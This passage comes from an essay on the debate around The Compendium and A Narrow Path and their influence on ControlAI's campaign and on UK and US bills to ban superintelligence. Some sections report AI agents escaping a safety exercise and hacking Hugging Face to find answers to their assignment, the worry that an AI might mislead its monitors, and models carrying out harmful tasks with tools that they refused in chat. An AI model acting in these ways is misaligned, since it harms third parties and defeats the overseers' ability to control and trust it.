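A former creationist also favored keeping the passage, but for a different reason. Most religious conservatives, the commenter argued, deny that humanity can go extinct, so cutting one sentence would not win them over, and groups that know how to address them should write their own case. This is the most informative comment in the exchange because it draws on experience of that audience. Still, the original request was a small one. The Compendium could have made its point, that a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's has far more than three times the effect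 on the world, without the opening sentence.

Akash, another commenter, liked the list of things readers could do but thought it too modest. The Compendium describes the most important problem in the world, says that almost everyone is approaching it wrongly, and then recommends posting on Twitter and talking to friends. Akash asked whether someone should leave a good job in technical safety research to do that. He suggested more ambitious examples, such as the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who in his view had recently achieved far more through public and policy work than through research. He also knew of about ten less famous people who had left technical research in the past year to help policymakers understand AI.

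One of the authors replied that they had cut a closing section on how such actions add up to preventing extinction, because they could not get it right in time. They had written the list for newcomers and were asking more experienced people to get in touch. The author wanted the second version to include larger projects and personally called joining government organisations "good and necessary". The reply explains the gap but does not answer Akash's objection, which the missing section was meant to address.

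### The charges against other safety groups

The long comment that proposed a constitution for AI also contains most of the detailed rebuttals of The Compendium's account of other safety groups. It has no reply from the authors.

The first dispute is over responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to adding safeguards when its models reach stated levels of capability. The Compendium treats them as part of a reactive approach that waits for danger to appear. The commenter pointed out that Anthropic defines each level and its tests before any model reaches it, and requires safeguards once one does. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute GovAI, supports this. In the original policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

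The Compendium also objects that no government enforces these policies and that companies can rewrite them as they like. The commenter agreed about enforcement but thought a company should revise its policy as it learns what works, so that any law eventually based on it is sensible. Later events support both views. GovAI reports that such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The commenter had in mind revisions based on what works, not on what competitors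 are doing, so the executive's reason supports The Compendium's complaint that a company can withdraw its own promise when keeping it becomes a burden.

The Compendium calls scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check unaided) another name for "whack-a-mole", in which developers train away one fault after another without fixing the cause. The long comment objected that this was unfair because the term covers too many strategies. A different commenter asked for evidence that training against bad behaviour fails to generalise. A researcher replied with three papers, including one of the researcher's own. The papers found that models that refuse to explain how to do something harmful will often do it when given the tools. The commenter who had asked for evidence answered that one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had refused in 85%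 of cases. The researcher agreed that some smarter models do better but remained worried about the gap. These results support a limited version of the charge, about safety training in chatbots, but provide little evidence about oversight methods that work differently.

The Compendium also questions whether people could check safety research done by AI, and compares the task to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. Another reader expected something more like smart scientists reviewing slightly smarter ones, who must reveal their thinking as they work and undergo tests in extreme situations. Which comparison is right depends largely on how fast AI improves. The Compendium argues that an AI about as capable as humanity could pass every human scientific frontier within weeks or months, which would leave little time when AI is only slightly smarter than its reviewers.

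The Compendium also accuses mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how AI models work, of helping companies race faster. One commenter could not see how, unless the research earns companies trust by making them look safer than they are. Understanding a model better could in principle help engineers improve it, but the charge needs an example of this happening.

The last dispute is over whether Anthropic broke its word. The Compendium quotes Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where the company says it does not usually publish certain work because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The Compendium contrasts this with Anthropic's release of Claude as a state-of-the-art model. The long comment supplied the sentences that follow the quotation, where Anthropic says it also tries to be thoughtful about demonstrating advanced capabilities.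 Anthropic says it trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. "Publish" therefore refers to research on how to make models more capable, and releasing a model does not contradict the statement.

The commenter is right that the shortened quotation is misleading, but there is better evidence for the wider charge. The EA Forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2022 that the company should build models close to the state of the art but not race ahead. In an earlier discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying much the same, but thought that Claude had been ahead of every public model when it came out. Another EA Forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*,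 argues that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. They later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that Anthropic described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. An impression given in conversation is not a written promise, but it is much closer to what *The Compendium* alleges than the sentence it quotes.

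### The quarrel in 2026

By February 2026 the complaint had shifted from the effects of other groups' work to what that work replaced. Alfour, who had devised ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan for asking lawmakers to prevent superintelligence, used "the Spectre" to name a tendency he saw throughout the AI safety community. He argued that for a decade it had given people respectable alternatives to telling the public and politicians about extinction. Technical people could test models or study how they work, and policy experts could join think tanks that almost never mention extinction to policymakers. In his view, each choice was defensible on its own, but together they had left the public and politicians uninformed. Experts had told ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, yet 112 UK lawmakers had backed its campaign.

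One critic counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112 supporters. A motion on the dangers of chatbots had attracted 33 members at about the same time, so the critic doubted that such support was hard to get. The critic then searched for statements by five of the 35 and found only one, Ben Lake, speaking about superintelligence. Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, one of the groups that test AI models. This is a good argument against dismissing such groups, because campaigners can show their findings to lawmakers.

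Alfour replied that he wanted to show that the experts were wrong and that many organisations had deliberately avoided the subject, not to measure ControlAI's impact. He thought it was dishonest for people who believe in the risk and work on AI policy not to say so clearly, and he criticised the UK AI Security Institute for leaving extinction out of a report on trends. The 112 signatures support his claim that lawmakers will listen, but they are not evidence that testing models is less useful than briefing politicians, and his critic was right to ask for such evidence.

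Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, then questioned ControlAI's honesty. He thought its earlier campaign against deepfakes had exaggerated the harm with cherry-picked statistics, and suspected that the real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading, pointed to the arguments on its website about fraud and non-consensual sexual images, and asked Habryka which passages exaggerated the danger. He also told his first critic to pause because he had been "triggered", and another commenter reminded him that both men were his allies.

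## Supporters and influence on later campaigns to ban superintelligence

David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, explained his support for *A Narrow Path* in a blog article, *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024). He sorted proposals by how many organisations worldwide could legally build superintelligence. He rejected letting many try while urging them to be careful, because some companies and armies would cut corners to win the race. He was wary of a single world project, since its AI might escape even from a very secure site. He also thought it would be hard to win support for a pause on all improvements in AI, because governments will want the medicines and cheap energy that weaker AI could bring.

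The remaining option was a ban on the specific steps that might lead to superintelligence. For a list of those steps, Wood turned to Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*, which he called "as good a starting point as any other" he had seen. His reservations were that other changes to AI systems might unexpectedly make them dangerous, and that an AI might mislead the people monitoring it. He therefore wanted urgent work on a science of intelligence, and a treaty that could become stricter if that work went badly.

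Wood also expected a ban to last longer than critics feared, partly because narrow AIs could help inspectors, whose methods might improve as fast as training methods spread. Koopmanschap and Barten's work on hidden chips gives little support for this. His other reason was that fewer people will want to build superintelligence once they understand the danger. This is more plausible, but it depends on persuading them.

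Wood chaired the webinar on the two documents and co-hosts the London Futurists podcast, on which Miotti appeared. The notes for that episode mention feedback "both positive and negative". Interviewing an author doesn't amount to endorsing the author's plan, though, and this also applies to the Future of Life Institute's interview with Leahy. The institute's page for the interview simply links to *The Compendium* as the document under discussion.

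The institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, later endorsed ControlAI's campaign. His endorsement appears on the group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, beside those of Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Lord Browne, a former UK defence secretary. Robinson praises ControlAI for informing policymakers and wants an international agreement. The actor Stephen Fry has urged MPs to introduce ControlAI's bill, according to ControlAI's page on its UK work. All four support the later campaign, but this is little evidence of what they think of the 2024 documents, which they may not have read.

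### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI writes in *Designing the DIP* that its Direct Institutional Plan (DIP) "applies the principles" of *A Narrow Path*. This is the best evidence that either document influenced later events. The plan is first to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, and then to inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask them to take a public position. Anyone can carry it out without joining ControlAI.

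ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists policies that a country could adopt at once:

- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence
- a ban on dangerous capabilities and precursors, such as automated AI research and hacking
- a duty on companies to show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities
- licences for developing advanced AI

Most of this comes from Phase 0. The first safety condition covers automated AI research, the duty on companies resembles the third, and *A Narrow Path* would use licences to enforce its ceiling on general intelligence. The ban on hacking fits the second condition more loosely, since hacking is only one way for an AI to break out. The order is also the same, with national laws first and an international agreement afterwards. ControlAI's description of the DIP calls for a ban but doesn't mention the 20-year term.

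*The Compendium* probably influenced the DIP too, although ControlAI does not credit it there. *Designing the DIP* complains that groups that test models find a danger, report it to a company or government, and hope that somebody acts. This closely resembles *The Compendium*'s attack on the reactive approach, and Alfour worked on both *The Compendium* and the DIP. The complaint applies in part to the DIP itself, which also needs legislators to act on what they hear, though it at least tells them which law to pass.

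### What lawmakers have signed

ControlAI began by asking British politicians to sign a short statement. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It says that specialised AI helps growth and public services, but that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

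The statement does not ask for a ban. A politician could sign it and still reject most of *A Narrow Path*, so counting signatures would overestimate support for the plan.

More than 20 parliamentarians signed in the first three months. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an EA Forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. On its home page, ControlAI now lists "125+" for the UK and more than 30 for Canada, and says it has briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries.

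About half of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it went on to sign. Roughly three staff did this work, and they started with no contacts in Parliament. Emails from the public brought in only an estimated five to ten signatures, so most of the support came from in-person or online briefings.

lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest. They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. Their figures do show unusual speed, but the ranking depends on whom one counts. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won over 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's 93 at Westminster in 16 months come to 70 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on the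 European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, whereas ControlAI had fewer than 50 MPs after 16 months. The referendum campaign did start with a famous issue and a sympathetic press.

The post also puts ControlAI's share of all parliamentarians at about 8.9%, apparently by dividing all 125 signatories by the membership of Westminster alone. Without the 32 signatories from other legislatures, the share is about 6.6%.

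### The ban bill at Westminster

The campaign moved from signatures to legislation in 2026. In January the House of Lords debated superintelligent AI, and one speaker named ControlAI as part of a growing coalition of experts, citizens and industry leaders (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). The debate also drew on a precedent for regulating ahead of the science. Baroness Warnock's committee had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days.

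In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted an amendment with its help that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. *A Narrow Path* had proposed a kill switch that companies would control.

Sobel went further on 8 September and introduced a bill to prohibit anyone in the UK from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft would also restrict precursor technologies and require the UK to begin negotiating an international agreement. The purpose clause in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* refers to achieving and maintaining prevention, with no end date. ControlAI wrote both *A Narrow Path* and the bill, and had said that the bill was meant to turn its policies into law,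 so the connection between the two is unusually clear.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a treaty. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter is a better measure of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because its signatories asked for one.

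The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Without government support the bill is unlikely to pass, because private members' bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. Parliament has continued to discuss the subject. In November, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and ControlAI supporter, was to lead a debate.

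### Similar proposals from other people

Outside ControlAI, the evidence of influence is much weaker, because many of the ideas in *A Narrow Path* are older than the document. In October 2023, Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce this ban and share the benefits among themselves, but would not restrict narrow AI. GUARD, the joint laboratory in *A Narrow Path*, is recognisably based on MAGIC. A later plan with a joint laboratory and a ban on rivals could therefore have come from either, or from the many earlier comparisons with nuclear research.

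Compute limits have a similar history. In March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide ceiling on the computation used in training, to be lowered as algorithms improved. *A Narrow Path* would need the same adjustment, because better algorithms weaken a fixed limit.

Four later proposals share the aim of *A Narrow Path*. Aguirre published the essay *Keep the Future Human*, and the Future of Life Institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*. MIRI researchers drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress.

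| Proposal | What it would prohibit | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) | AI that is autonomous, general and at least as intelligent as people, mainly through caps on computation | No fixed date |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
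| MIRI's draft agreement (November 2025) | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and dangerous research | Until proper safeguards exist |
| Sanders–Casar Act (September 2026) | Superintelligence, and for a time work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when a new department is staffed and has set rules |

Aguirre almost certainly knew of *A Narrow Path*, since his institute had interviewed Miotti about it five months before his essay came out. But in March 2023 the institute had called for a pause on training models stronger than GPT-4, so he did not need to get the idea of limiting AI development from Miotti. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence and cites nothing. It would lift its ban when two conditions are met, rather than after the 20 years proposed in *A Narrow Path*.

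MIRI reviewed *A Narrow Path* within weeks of publication, so its staff also knew the plan. The draft treaty reflects MIRI's own objection to a fixed term, and its limit on training continues Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal. The two groups seem to have reached similar policies because they held similar beliefs, though MIRI may have taken details from *A Narrow Path*.

The American bill resembles *A Narrow Path* more closely. Its sponsors want a domestic ban, a regulator that approves advanced systems, and international agreements to extend the ban. The bill also covers what they call precursor characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify the system's own functions. The last resembles *A Narrow Path*'s proposed ban on AIs improving AIs. In November Casar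 called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

Neither the September announcement by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders nor *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, mentions *A Narrow Path* or *The Compendium*. The announcement focuses on AI agents that had escaped from company control, and on promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop if their systems became unsafe. In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) cites a figure of 10²⁵ operations from the sponsors' longer summary, but this figure was already in the European Union's AI Act and need not have come from either document. There is better evidence that the Future of Life Institute's statement influenced Sanders, since an EA Forum post connected it with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026),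 which he had proposed in March 2026.

The bill also defines superintelligence differently from *A Narrow Path*. The sponsors' one-page summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, that would ban AGI, whereas *A Narrow Path* set its ceiling to stop systems from becoming superhuman. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would outlaw. Mowshowitz had worried about the same definition problem in *A Narrow Path*.

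### The prediction that nobody new would listen

One LessWrong commenter had predicted in 2024 that *The Compendium* would persuade nobody new and that its authors lacked the political strength to succeed.

Later events have weakened the second part in one respect. According to lgonza and the co-author, when ControlAI began contacting British politicians in December 2024, the US congressman Ted Lieu was the only serving legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Less than two years later, a group led by one of *The Compendium*'s authors had drafted a bill, found an MP to introduce it, and won support for it from more than 70 parliamentarians.

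It is harder to credit *The Compendium* with persuading the politicians, who signed after briefings from ControlAI's staff. The statement they signed appeals to the authority of scientists and company heads and does not use *The Compendium*'s arguments about evolution, chess or the lack of a theory of intelligence. The campaign might have gone the same way even if the document had persuaded none of the newcomers who read it. *The Compendium* may have helped indirectly, by recruiting volunteers or giving the staff practice in explaining the risk, but this cannot be determined from the signatures.

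Public opinion is even weaker evidence for its influence, because much of the public already agreed. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, 63% of US voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. In a Future of Life Institute survey later that year, 64% of American adults said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. Groups that want regulation commissioned all three polls, and the results can't show a trend because the questions differ. They do suggest that many voters already had the fear that ControlAI was raising with politicians.

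The case for a ban became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Axios also describes a wider political realignment, in which Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both oppose new data centres. A politician who distrusts large technology companies or worries about jobs can come to support a ban without *The Compendium*'s argument about extinction.

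The commenter correctly predicted that the authors would struggle to win over decision-makers. Most of the lawmakers who have signed are outside government. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. In Washington, the ITIF, a technology think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' worry about superintelligence, told Roll Call it wanted "a more measured approach".

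In the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". *The Compendium* had called on readers to reject that belief. By early December 2026, neither the British nor the American ban had become law.
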